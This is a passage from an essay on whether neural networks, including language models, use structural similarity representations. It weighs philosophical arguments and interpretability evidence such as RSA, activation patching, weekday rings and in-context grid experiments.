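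Multiplying all the second unit's activation values by 5 puts cat and dog 5 apart, so the comparing system wrongly labels them as different kinds of thing. A classifier that labels something an animal whenever the first unit's activation is below 3 still makes no mistakes, because it doesn't use the distance.

People may also compare patterns of activity when they judge how similar two things are. In *Representational similarity analysis in neuroimaging*, Roskies (2021) describes a study in which Charest and colleagues scanned people looking at familiar and unfamiliar objects. For familiar objects, differences between individuals' brain activity predicted differences between their similarity judgements. Shea regards this as good evidence that people base such judgements on distances between patterns, though it is still a correlation.

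In a transformer, the clearest candidate is attention, the operation by which the vector at one position in a text draws information from the vectors at other positions. Each attention head, one of several units of this kind in a layer, scores a pair of vectors by

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{x}^\top M\,\mathbf{y}$$

where $M$ is a matrix fixed by training. Here both vectors are present in the same run, and what happens next depends on a relation between them. If $M$ were the identity matrix and all the vectors had the same length, a higher score would always mean a smaller Euclidean distance, because $\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{y}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$. But training can produce any number of other matrices. The score of $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{y}$ can even differ from that of $\mathbf{y}$ with $\mathbf{x}$, which is impossible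 for a distance. A researcher who measures Euclidean distances in the residual stream could find a neat arrangement that no head uses, and miss the relation that the heads do use.

Shea adds that the relation must exist independently of how later processes react to the vehicles. Otherwise we could call two vectors similar whenever the next layer treats them alike, and every classifier would trivially use the structure of its activations. This requirement limits what his earlier proposal, processing topography analysis, can show. Measuring distances by their effect on the next layer is a good way to find out which differences matter, but the next layer can't use a similarity that consists only in its own reactions. Attention scores seem to be a borderline case, since the matrix used to compare the vectors belongs to the head that compares them.

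### Doubts about content

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that brains may exploit structural similarities, but they deny that this gives the brain's states any content. A person who works out the position of the moon from the height of the tide may get it wrong, but the tide itself is not right or wrong about the moon. They see no reason to treat a pattern of brain activity differently just because it has the right structure and helps to guide behaviour.

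Some defenders reply that a system which detects and corrects mismatches must have something that can be inaccurate. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto object by imagining a machine with a set of keys, only one of which fits a lock. The machine tries each key in turn, moves to the next when it meets resistance, and stops when the lock opens. It responds to mismatches, but none of the keys describes the lock.

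The example counts against the view that responding to a mismatch is sufficient for content. It is less effective against Shea, because the machine responds only to resistance. Only the lock is sensitive to the key's shape, and the lock is the target, not a later stage of the machine's processing.

Segundo-Ortin and Hutto have a better argument, based on the difference between being like a map and being used as one. In a 2013 experiment by Pfeiffer and Foster, rats searched for food in an arena two metres square with 36 marked locations, returning to a home location between searches. Just before a rat set off, its place cells fired in a sequence that traced the path it was about to take. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto grant that this activity may help to explain how rats find their way. But they argue that it would count as planning only if other parts of the brain evaluated the sequences and chose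 between them, and nobody had shown where or how this happens.

More recent work partly answers this doubt. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, cite a 2020 experiment in which stimulating place cells made animals behave as though they were at the location those cells respond to. This is strong evidence that later processing uses the cells, but it doesn't show that later processing uses the relations between them, which a map requires. To test this, researchers would need to change which cells activate one another while leaving each cell's response to its own location intact.

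Another critic, Marco Facchin, has argued that detectors are structural representations, which is a problem for the loose definition but not for the strict one. He has also argued that no published description of neuronal activity, at any scale, reports a structural representation. This challenges neuroscientists in particular, because in an artificial network we can read every activation value and weight, so if the relevant relations are there, we can find them and check what depends on them.

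According to Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, Matej Kohár argues that a vehicle's similarity to its target depends on the vehicle's own structure, so we can explain a system's success by that structure without mentioning similarity or representation. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that similarity is a relation between two things, so it can't depend on only one of them. If a city moves its streets, a map of the city stops being accurate even though the map hasn't changed.

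This reply is correct, but Kohár could make the weaker claim that the shapes of the map and the streets together explain why a traveller arrives, and that it is not obvious what we add by saying they are similar. One thing we add is an account of what could have been different without affecting the result. A map at another scale or in other colours would have worked just as well, because it would have had the same structure. Likewise, rotating the activation space of the comparing system would change the values of its units but not its answers. We could not learn this from a list of the actual activation values.

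### What a similarity analysis contributes

Mamak and Miłkowski defend a positive account of representational similarity analysis (RSA), on which it detects a network of correspondences. They start from systems of classification, such as a program that reads typewritten pages. The program classifies ink marks as letters, and it works because its classification agrees with the typist's. On their account, RSA involves two such correspondences. One links objects to the distances between the activity patterns they produce, and the other links one system's distances to another's.

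Mamak and Miłkowski speak of a network because the same activity can belong to several classifications at once. One processing route might classify a pattern of activity in the visual cortex by shape, and another by motion. The brain can then compare the results and detect an error, an ability they consider essential to representation.

They also think that resemblance explains why the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, separates animate from inanimate things in both humans and macaques. Within these groups are smaller ones, such as faces. We would have no reason to expect such groups if the brain assigned patterns to objects arbitrarily, as a computer assigns memory addresses.

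That is true, but an artificial network could develop neat groups of activations without ever using the relations between them. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations even before training, and training makes activations more alike for inputs that require the same output. The paper's definition of partial correspondence doesn't rule out such cases, because it requires only that the match hold for at least some of the items and categories, which is true of almost any two classifications. Whether the structure represents anything therefore depends on how good the match is and whether the system uses it.

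Mamak and Miłkowski agree that use is necessary. They require that the content affect later processes that can detect error, and they concede that RSA can show this only to a limited extent. NETtalk corrected its errors only during training, when the researchers supplied the right answers. Afterwards, nothing in the network could detect a wrong sound, so by this demanding standard the trained network did not represent vowels. Harding requires only that a representation be able to mislead the later layers, even if the system cannot detect the error.

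Roskies reaches a similar view of RSA from the study of brain scans. She thinks it can reveal a good deal about how brains organise content. For instance, pictures of faces don't form a separate group in early visual areas, but they do in later ones. Later still, pictures of one person give similar patterns whichever way the head is turned. Some processing between these stages must have extracted the person's identity.

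But each voxel in a scan covers millions of neurons, and its value is an estimate based on blood flow, which has no role in the brain's computations. Roskies therefore calls voxel patterns proxy vehicles, which indicate where to look for the real ones. She considers it a more serious limitation that RSA shows only that information about structure is present, not that later processes use it. She calls what RSA finds "provisional representations".

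She also argues that psychologists have accepted representations on no better evidence. In 1971, Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same three-dimensional object. The time people took increased in proportion to the angle between the two objects, and many psychologists concluded that people rotate mental images. The experiment gave no access to any vehicle, but it tied the supposed representation closely to behaviour. RSA of brain scans usually points to a place in the brain, but often doesn't tie the supposed representation to anything the person does.

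The comparison is a fair defence of using RSA to generate hypotheses, as Roskies recommends. The case for stopping there is much weaker for artificial networks, because researchers can record the actual units instead of relying on proxies and, as Roskies notes, can find out relatively easily what causes what.

### Four dimensions of evidence

Pohl and colleagues offer a way to place RSA among the other methods neuroscientists use. They distinguish four things that a study can show about a response $r$ and a feature $s$ that $r$ might represent, where $n$ stands for any other feature. Mutual information can measure three of them. The last column applies them to Network 1, taking the kind of object as $s$ and its size as $n$.

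| Dimension | Question | Measure | Network 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How much does the response reveal about the feature? | $I(s;r)/H(s)$ | 1 |
| Specificity | How much of the response's variation does the feature explain? | $I(s;r)/H(r)$ | 0.5 |
| Invariance | With the feature fixed, is the response unaffected by other features? | $1 - I(n;r \mid s)/H(r \mid s)$ | 0 |
| Functionality | Do later processes use the information? | Changing the response and observing the effects | Depends on the later layers |

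If the four objects are equally likely, specifying the vector takes two bits and specifying the kind takes one. Sensitivity is 1 because the vector determines the kind. Specificity is 0.5 because the kind accounts for only one of the vector's two bits. The other bit specifies the object's size, so invariance is 0.

According to Pohl and colleagues, RSA mainly provides evidence about sensitivity and invariance. Large distances between categories indicate that the response is sensitive to the category, and small distances within a category indicate that it is invariant to other differences. The inference to invariance fails in Network 1, where the template for kind scores above 0.99 but the layer's invariance to size is 0. If we swap the two features, treating size as $s$ and kind as $n$, all three information measures stay the same.

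In a brain, noise would obscure small differences between activity patterns first, so a small distance between two patterns is some evidence that later areas can't use the difference. Artificial networks usually have no such noise.

Functionality is a matter of cause and effect, so correlations alone can't establish it. Pohl and colleagues give the example of experimenters who stimulated motion-sensitive neurons in monkeys and changed the direction of motion that the animals reported. We can also ask whether distances are functional, treating the distance between two vectors as the response and sameness of kind as the feature. In both the comparing system and the ordinary classifier built on Network 1, the distance is perfectly sensitive to sameness of kind, but only the comparing system uses the distance. Their dissimilarity matrices are identical, so no RSA score could distinguish the two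 systems, but multiplying the second unit's activation values by 5 would.

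## How can one test whether a network uses the structure?

To find out whether a network uses a structure, researchers have to change the network's activations, as we did by rescaling one unit of Network 1, and see what happens to the output. Harding sets out what such an experiment needs to show about a property like part of speech, and we can adapt these conditions to distances.

### Harding's conditions, restated for distances

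The information condition, one of Harding's three, requires only a successful probe. To test for use, the researcher alters an activation vector so that every plausible probe for the property gives less certain predictions, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse "in an expected way".

Suppose a language model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after a singular subject. Erasing the information about grammatical number should bring both to about 50 percent. If the model instead gave "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, its output might be worse, but it would still distinguish singular from plural.

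To test for misrepresentation, a researcher takes an input that the network gets wrong and shifts the input's vector towards the correct value of the property. If this improves the output in the expected way, the original vector misrepresented the input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the three criteria to a small network whose tasks include judging whether two faces show the same expression. Part of the network can misrepresent two inputs as the same, which may help explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

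For a similarity structure, a match with a template replaces the successful probe. The intervention moves one point, which changes its distances to the others. If the network uses the structure, it should then make the particular mistakes one would predict from the point's new position.

The comparing system built on Network 1 answers "same kind" when two vectors are less than 2 apart. If we move dog from (1, 1) to (4, 1), it is 1.4 from car, 1 from lorry and 3.2 from cat, so the system should class it with the vehicles. But the ordinary classifier, which labels anything below 3 on the first unit an animal, would make the same mistake. Moving dog to (1, 5) is a better test, because the comparing system should no longer answer "same kind" for cat and dog, while the classifier should still label both as animals. The test therefore has to produce an error that we would expect only if later processing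 depends on distance, not just any change in the output.

Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged is hard to meet. Moving one of $n$ points changes its distances to the other $n-1$. It can also produce a vector that the network never produces by itself, and a strange output may then show only that later layers can't process that vector properly.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which Huang and Chang used on their object-counting network, reduces this last risk because the new activations come from a real input. The researcher runs the network on this source input and saves the vector at one layer. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces the vector at the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers continue from there. If the output changes to the one expected for the source input, the later layers depend on something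 in that vector.

It is also possible to patch only some directions in activation space. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the patched vector is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + R R^\top(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h})$$

where $\mathbf{h}_s$ comes from the source input. This replaces the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along the columns of $R$ and keeps the rest. In Network 1, patching the first axis from lorry (5, 1) into cat (1, 0) gives (5, 0), which is the vector for car. If the output changes from "animal" to "vehicle", the network uses the first axis.

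Patching the whole vector gives little evidence about whether a network uses the structure. Replacing the vector for Monday with the one for Friday changes its distance to every other day's vector, but it also changes everything else the vector carries about the day. A network that used each day's vector as an arbitrary code, ignoring the distances between vectors, would still respond to the patch as though the day were Friday.

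### The ring of weekdays

A well-known structure in language models is a ring of weekdays. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found it in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large set. The researchers grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and examined what each group contributed to the rebuilt vectors. In one group the seven days formed a ring in calendar order, and in another the months did.

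They counted a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation could split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They also argued that Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B use the rings to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. Their evidence included interventions on the rings.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later model, adds ordinary numbers rather than moving round the ring, for example three places from Friday to Monday. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February.

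They patched only a few directions, which a training procedure had selected because patching them changed the answer as predicted. When they patched the sum from a prompt such as "6+8=" into a question about months, the model named the matching month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without a patch. Patching from questions about months into addition prompts made the model output the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high. The model had often added correctly even when it named the wrong month, since patching from those questions produced the right sum 63 percent of the time.

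The ring was also in the wrong place for the computation. The answer starts to form at layer 18, at the last position of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues could find a ring at the position of the weekday or month, but they could not reliably find one at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

Llama-3.1-8B uses circles of numbers to do the addition in questions about months, weekdays and hours. On a circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a point because they have the same last digit. The researchers traced the sum to 28 neurons in layer 18, which fall into groups for periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Changing positions on these circles changed the model's answers, but only when the researchers made the change ten times stronger than the natural activations.

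This is consistent with the finding that interventions on the weekday ring can affect the answer. If later layers use the position on the ring only to identify the day, moving it to Friday will change the answer whether those layers compute by rotating around a ring or by adding numbers. The ring may help the model identify the starting day. A researcher who found the ring and saw that patching it changed the answer could still be wrong about what the model does with it.

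### Moving along the ring

Patching from one day to another doesn't test the points in between. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested those points in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer 28 activation vectors for each correct answer and joined the seven averages with a smooth curve in calendar order.

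They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the seven days, plus one entry for all other tokens, and the distance between two outputs $p$ and $q$ is

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\|\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\|$$

where the square root applies to each entry. The outputs also form a ring, because the model puts most of the probability on the right day and much of the rest on its neighbours. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters of the alphabet.

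These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers knew the order of the days when they drew the curves. If the seven vectors had no structure and were all equally far apart, a curve through them in calendar order would still be about three times as long from Monday to Thursday as from Monday to Tuesday. The same would be true of seven equally distant outputs, so the two sets of lengths would correlate almost perfectly. Straight-line distances between activation vectors avoid this problem. Their correlation with distances along the output curve was 0.89 for weekdays, but only 0.53 for months and 0.36 for another task, people's ages.

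The researchers then moved activations from one day to another in small steps. Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly through the days in between, while along a straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. The outputs' total deviation from those the model gives without intervention was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the straight line. Some of this advantage is also built in, because a curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday.

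The researchers also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a given path along the output curve. The activation paths they found fitted the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. This is better evidence because the search could have found other activations, although only within 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve.

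Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, built the same kind of curve in the same model and reached a different conclusion about the points between days. They moved the activation at layer 2 instead of layer 28, leaving many layers to process it. The output stayed almost the same near each day and changed quickly between days.

They also measured how much a small push at layer 2 altered the activations at layer 28. The effect was smallest at the seven days and larger everywhere between them. Earlier studies had found that the activations a network normally produces tend to lie in regions where small pushes have little effect, so this pattern around the ring suggests seven separate states. The smooth changes at layer 28 may arise because that layer is close to the output, leaving few later layers to amplify or suppress a change.

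If points between the days have content, they might stand for times of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day's position towards the previous day, and phrases for late times shift it towards the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

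They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and recorded the hour it predicted. Moving the day's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This is an example of an error condition. If positions between days stood for times and the model used them, the first move should have changed the hour. The second move shows that the model could respond to a change of that size.

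Uncertainty between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the two days. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the words before a day's name shifted all seven positions together. After the researchers subtracted this common shift, the points fell into seven clusters.

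Days are an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, since there are only seven. Part of the pattern of sensitivity also came from the words for the days in the output, although some of it remained when the researchers excluded those words. A dissimilarity matrix could not have shown whether the states are separate, because it has no entries for points between the seven averages. The results also don't show that later layers ignore the distances between the days, since later layers can still use relations between separate states.

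### A graph described only in the prompt

The weekday ring comes from training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a model would form a new structure for familiar words from the prompt alone. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a square grid and wrote out a random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. Llama-3.1-8B received only this sequence and had to continue it.

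The researchers averaged each word's activation vectors over the last 50 words of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the arrangement of the averages came to resemble the grid. When the researchers used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

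The activations changed shortly before the model's predictions rapidly improved. Park and colleagues found that the model's learning curve did not match the accuracy it would have had by only copying pairs that had already appeared. In a preliminary intervention, they also altered the directions that carried the grid, which affected the model's ability to predict a valid next word.

Another experiment put the seven weekdays in a scrambled order on a ring. The ordinary week still occupied the two directions of greatest variation in the model's activity, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With a long enough prompt, the model's predictions followed the new ring, even though a template for the ordinary week would probably have scored higher than one for the new order.

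Structure of this sort could also arise as a by-product. Suppose a layer adds a little of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. Neighbours on the grid often follow each other in the walk, so their vectors would come to share components. The distances would then reflect the grid even if no later layer used them.

### Inert and deployable representations

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use such a structure for anything else. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and inert in that context if it doesn't, even if a researcher can decode it. A flexibly deployable representation is also deployable in contexts other than the one that produced it.

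Yetman objects to a similar feature of Harding's account, in which a pattern represents something only relative to a task. He accepts this for particular applications but thinks a general theory should avoid it. Flexible deployment partly answers the objection, since it treats use across several tasks as more than use in one.

Lepori and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13b. They arranged words on 4-by-4 grids, 5-by-5 grids, and lines of 16 or 25 positions. For the grids they gave the model a random walk, as Park and colleagues had done, and for the lines a list of neighbouring pairs. They then used two measures of whether the activations reflected the arrangement. One is a normalised Dirichlet energy,

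$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\|^2}{\sum_{i,j}\|\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\|^2}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. It falls as neighbours move closer together relative to the other words. The other measure is the distance correlation,

$$D = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\|\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\|_2,\ \|G_i-G_j\|_1\big)$$

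where $G_i$ gives the row and column of word $i$, so that $\|G_i-G_j\|_1$ is the number of steps between two words. This amounts to RSA with the grid as a template.

The measures can give different results. If we treat Network 1 as a 2-by-2 grid, with cat next to dog and car, its energy is 0.5, the same as for a perfect square. But its distance correlation is only 0.53, compared with 1 for a square, because the animals are much further from the vehicles than from each other.

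In the first experiment, the models had to name a valid next word, either immediately or after a delay. For immediate prediction, the researchers placed the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the next word continued it. For delayed prediction, they put the walk in the user's message, so several formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The models did well at immediate prediction but struggled after the delay, and longer walks didn't help. Both measures of the structure were about the same in the two conditions, and slightly better in the delayed one, so a worse structure could not explain the worse answers.

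The second experiment added a rule. After the walk, the prompt gave up to ten example pairs, each matching a word with the word at a fixed position relative to it, such as two cells below. The model then had to complete a new pair. Accuracy was generally poor, but on the 4-by-4 grid it reached about 40 percent for the rules "one down" and "two down".

Even this may not reflect much use of the grid. For "one down", Lepori and colleagues calculate that a model choosing at random among a word's known neighbours would be right 33 percent of the time. For "two down", the 4-by-4 grid allows only eight pairs, and the prompt gave six of them. Those six pairs contain 12 of the 16 words and the question contains another, so a model that guessed among the remaining three would also be right a third of the time.

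Some models could follow the rules when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, exceeding 75 percent accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid. The difficulty seems to have been in applying a structure learned from the walk. The models' representations of the words also matched the grid less accurately in the examples than in the walk, so the structure was partly lost by the time the models had to use it.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that representations learned from the prompt are largely inert. Their results are good evidence that a model cannot always use a structure that is clear in its activations. The results are weaker evidence that the structure had no causal role, because they did not intervene on it. Success at immediate prediction also does not show that the models used the distances.

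They also gave the rule task to four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy dropped sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were close to perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, and nobody outside the companies could examine their activations.

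### A new order for the week

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, obtained a much more favourable result by stating the structure in the prompt. The prompt said that the normal calendar no longer applied and listed the days in a new order. They then asked questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?" and recorded the activation vector at the last position before the answer, at a layer three quarters of the way through the network. For each day, they averaged these vectors over different wordings and over one to six steps. They compared the distances between these averages with two templates, one for the new order and one for the ordinary week.

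In Gemma-31B, the RSA score was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the old one, averaged over ten scrambled weeks. The scores for months were 0.81 and 0.05.

The result for weekdays is more convincing than the one for months. If the activation before an answer mostly reflects the answer itself, averaging over one to six steps would automatically produce a ring of months, because the six months after January share five with the six after February but none with the six after July. With seven days, the six steps cover each of the other six days once, so averaging cannot create the new ring. The new order also scored higher than the old one when the prompt only mentioned a day or put it in a short story.

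David and Fomin then used patching to test whether the model used what they call the map. Suppose the new order puts Thursday after Monday and Sunday after Friday. When asked what follows Monday, the model should answer "Thursday". If the researchers overwrite the activation at the word "Monday" with the one for "Friday", the model should answer "Sunday". Under the ordinary calendar, the same patch should produce "Saturday".

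Gemma-31B followed this pattern in every trial, across 42 pairs of days in each of two scrambled weeks, where chance would be about 14 percent. A random vector of the same length produced the predicted answer only at the chance rate. The real vector also did no better than chance when the researchers wrote it at the wrong position, except in early layers.

The results depended on model size. The last two columns of the table give the share of patched answers that followed the calendar in the prompt, at whichever layer the patch worked best.

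| Model | RSA with new order | RSA with ordinary week | Patch under new order | Patch under ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

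Only the three models with perfect scores for both patches had a deep layer where the patch worked at the right position but not at the wrong one. In the smaller models, it worked only in early layers, where it may do little more than change the input word. Llama-3.1-8B did not form the new ring, with a score of 0.08.

Qwen-9B's activations fitted the ordinary week much better than the new order, but 89 percent of its patched answers followed the new order. So a model can pass the patching test even when its activations barely form the ring that the test is supposed to show it using. To name the day after Friday, the model only has to find "Friday" in the prompt's list and read the next entry.

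The same activation leads to different answers under different calendars, so David and Fomin argue that the patch rules out a stored lookup. It rules out a fixed table in the weights, but the model could still be using a lookup in the prompt. The models' mistakes also fit a lookup in the prompt. The larger models named the next day correctly without intermediate reasoning, but their accuracy fell when they had to go two or more steps, and it recovered when they worked through the order one step at a time. David and Fomin say that the patch shows where the model reads the day's identity but doesn't show that the ring carries it.

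### Why the results differ

Differences between the prompts partly explain why one structure was largely inert and the other was causally used. When the prompt is a random walk, the model has to infer the grid from thousands of steps or fewer, while a stated rule gives it the whole order. The coordinate experiment suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because the same models did much better once the prompt described the grid.

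The tasks also differed. Naming the next day in a listed order requires one link, which the prompt already contains. In the rule task, the model must work out a relation from examples and apply it to a word whose partner isn't given. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, since the largest open models in the two studies had 27 and 31 billion parameters, although they came from different generations.

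The researchers also measured activations in different places. Lepori and colleagues, like Park and colleagues, used the activations of the words themselves, while David and Fomin used the last position before the answer. David and Fomin found that activations at the day's own position still reflected the ordinary order of the week, and that the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. This may partly explain why the ordinary order dominated in Park and colleagues' experiment but not in David and Fomin's.

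So the two studies are compatible. In one, the activations matched a structure that the models mostly failed to apply. In the other, the models applied a stated order to whichever day the activation specified, and their activations usually matched that order. Neither study moved a point within the structure while keeping the rest of its content fixed.

Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to testing this with a 5-by-5 grid of words that Llama-3.1-8B had learned from a random walk. They fitted a surface through the average activations for the 25 words and moved the model's activations along it. Moving in one direction shifted the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways change, and moving in the other shifted them sideways with little vertical change. This is evidence that the activations affect the model's immediate predictions. But the surface passes through the average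 vector for every word, so a model that treated those vectors as 25 arbitrary codes might also have produced much of this orderly movement.

For the scrambled week, a more direct test would be to patch only the part of the vector that lies in the plane containing the new ring. If the model's answer changed to match the patched-in day, the ring would carry the day's identity. To test whether the model uses the distances, researchers would need to ask a question whose answer depends on them, such as which of two days is nearer to a third in the new order. They could then move one day's point closer to the third day's point, without changing which day it stands for, and see whether the answer changed.

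## When does a similarity score mislead about what a network represents?

Researchers can calculate a similarity score from recorded activations alone, which is easier than patching, where they have to run the network and alter it. But the score can mislead in two ways. It may be low for two networks that do exactly the same thing (a false mismatch), or high for two networks that respond to different properties of their inputs or do different things with them (a false match).

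### Same outputs, different distances

In Network 1, the hidden activation values are (1, 0) for cat, (1, 1) for dog, (5, 0) for car and (5, 1) for lorry. Suppose that the network's units are linear, so that each activation value is a weighted sum, and that one output unit identifies large objects by multiplying the second hidden value by 20 and subtracting 10. If we multiply the second hidden unit's incoming weights by ten, its activation values become ten times larger. If we also divide its outgoing weight by ten, from 20 to 2, the output unit receives 2 × 10 for dog instead of 20 × 1. The same cancellation happens for every input, so the network's behaviour doesn't change.

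The distances in the hidden layer have changed a great deal:

| Pairs | Original distance | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog, car–lorry | 1 | 10 |
| cat–car, dog–lorry | 4 | 4 |
| cat–lorry, dog–car | 4.12 | 10.77 |

The cat's nearest neighbour is now the car instead of the dog. The Pearson correlation between the old and new distances is about −0.38, and linear CKA between the two versions is 0.22. The Spearman correlation is +0.5, for the same reason as with Networks 1 and 3. A researcher using templates would conclude that the original layer groups the objects by kind and the rescaled layer groups them by size.

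The general argument takes one line. A linear network with one hidden layer computes $W_2 W_1\mathbf{x}$, where $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden layer and $W_2$ the weights out of it. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,\mathbf{x} = W_2 W_1\,\mathbf{x}$$

Each hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$ becomes $Q\mathbf{h}$, so the squared distance between two of them becomes

$$(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)^\top Q^\top Q\,(\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j)$$

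Rotations and reflections leave this unchanged. But in the example, $Q$ multiplies the second axis by ten, so $Q^\top Q$ multiplies squared differences along that axis by 100.

Newman's objection arises because researchers looking for a match are free to rearrange the points of a wide layer. The problem here is that the network itself could have almost any similarity structure and still perform its task.

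Non-linear units restrict the freedom but do not remove it. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output 0 for negative totals, allow the same rescaling as in the example, since a total ten times larger gives an output ten times larger, but mixing several units together would usually change the outputs. NETtalk's units squeeze their totals into the range from 0 to 1, so even the rescaling would not cancel exactly.

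If directions carry content, the contents haven't changed, because the first axis still stands for kind and the second for size. If the most obvious clusters carry it, the contents have changed, although the change could never show up in the network's behaviour. Judging by the clusters alone therefore gives the wrong answer here, and the negative correlation suggests a difference in content where there is none.

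This depends on the next layer being able to undo the change. The comparing system has no weights that could compensate, so the new distances matter for that system.

### Which solutions fix the similarity structure?

Separately trained networks often arrive at similar arrangements, even though many others would also work. This is probably because training favours some solutions over others.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed linear networks that learn which properties belong to which items, such as that a canary can fly. The task determines the hidden layer only up to an invertible matrix $Q$, as above. But when the initial weights are small, $Q$ ends up close to a rotation, which preserves distances. When two networks started from different small random weights, their individual units responded differently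 but their similarity matrices were nearly identical. Two networks with large random initial weights also learned the same input-output map, but their similarity matrices differed.

The rescaling example helps to explain why the size of the weights matters. Let $a$ be the sum of the squared weights into a hidden unit and $b$ the sum of the squared weights out of it. Multiplying the unit's activation values by $\alpha$ changes the total to

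$$\alpha^2 a + \frac{b}{\alpha^2}$$

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Any pressure towards small weights therefore favours one particular scale for each unit. Saxe and colleagues prove the general result for linear networks: if two of them solve the same task with the smallest possible weights, their similarity matrices must be identical. The similarities between their outputs then also follow from those in the hidden layer,

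$$\Sigma^{\hat y} = (\Sigma^h)^2$$

where the matrices hold the dot products between the output vectors and between the hidden vectors for each pair of items. This assumes that the inputs are roughly uncorrelated. Where the assumption holds, a researcher could use the equation as a check, since a network that violates it has not found the smallest weights.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out all the solutions for linear networks with one hidden layer and sorted them into four types by what the weights minimise besides the training error.

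| What else the solution minimises | Does the task fix the similarity matrix? | Noise that favours the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | None |
| The size of the overall input-output map | No | Noise in the inputs |
| The size of the hidden activations and outgoing weights | Yes | Noise in the weights |
| The size of all the weights | Yes | Noise in the weights, if the inputs are uncorrelated |

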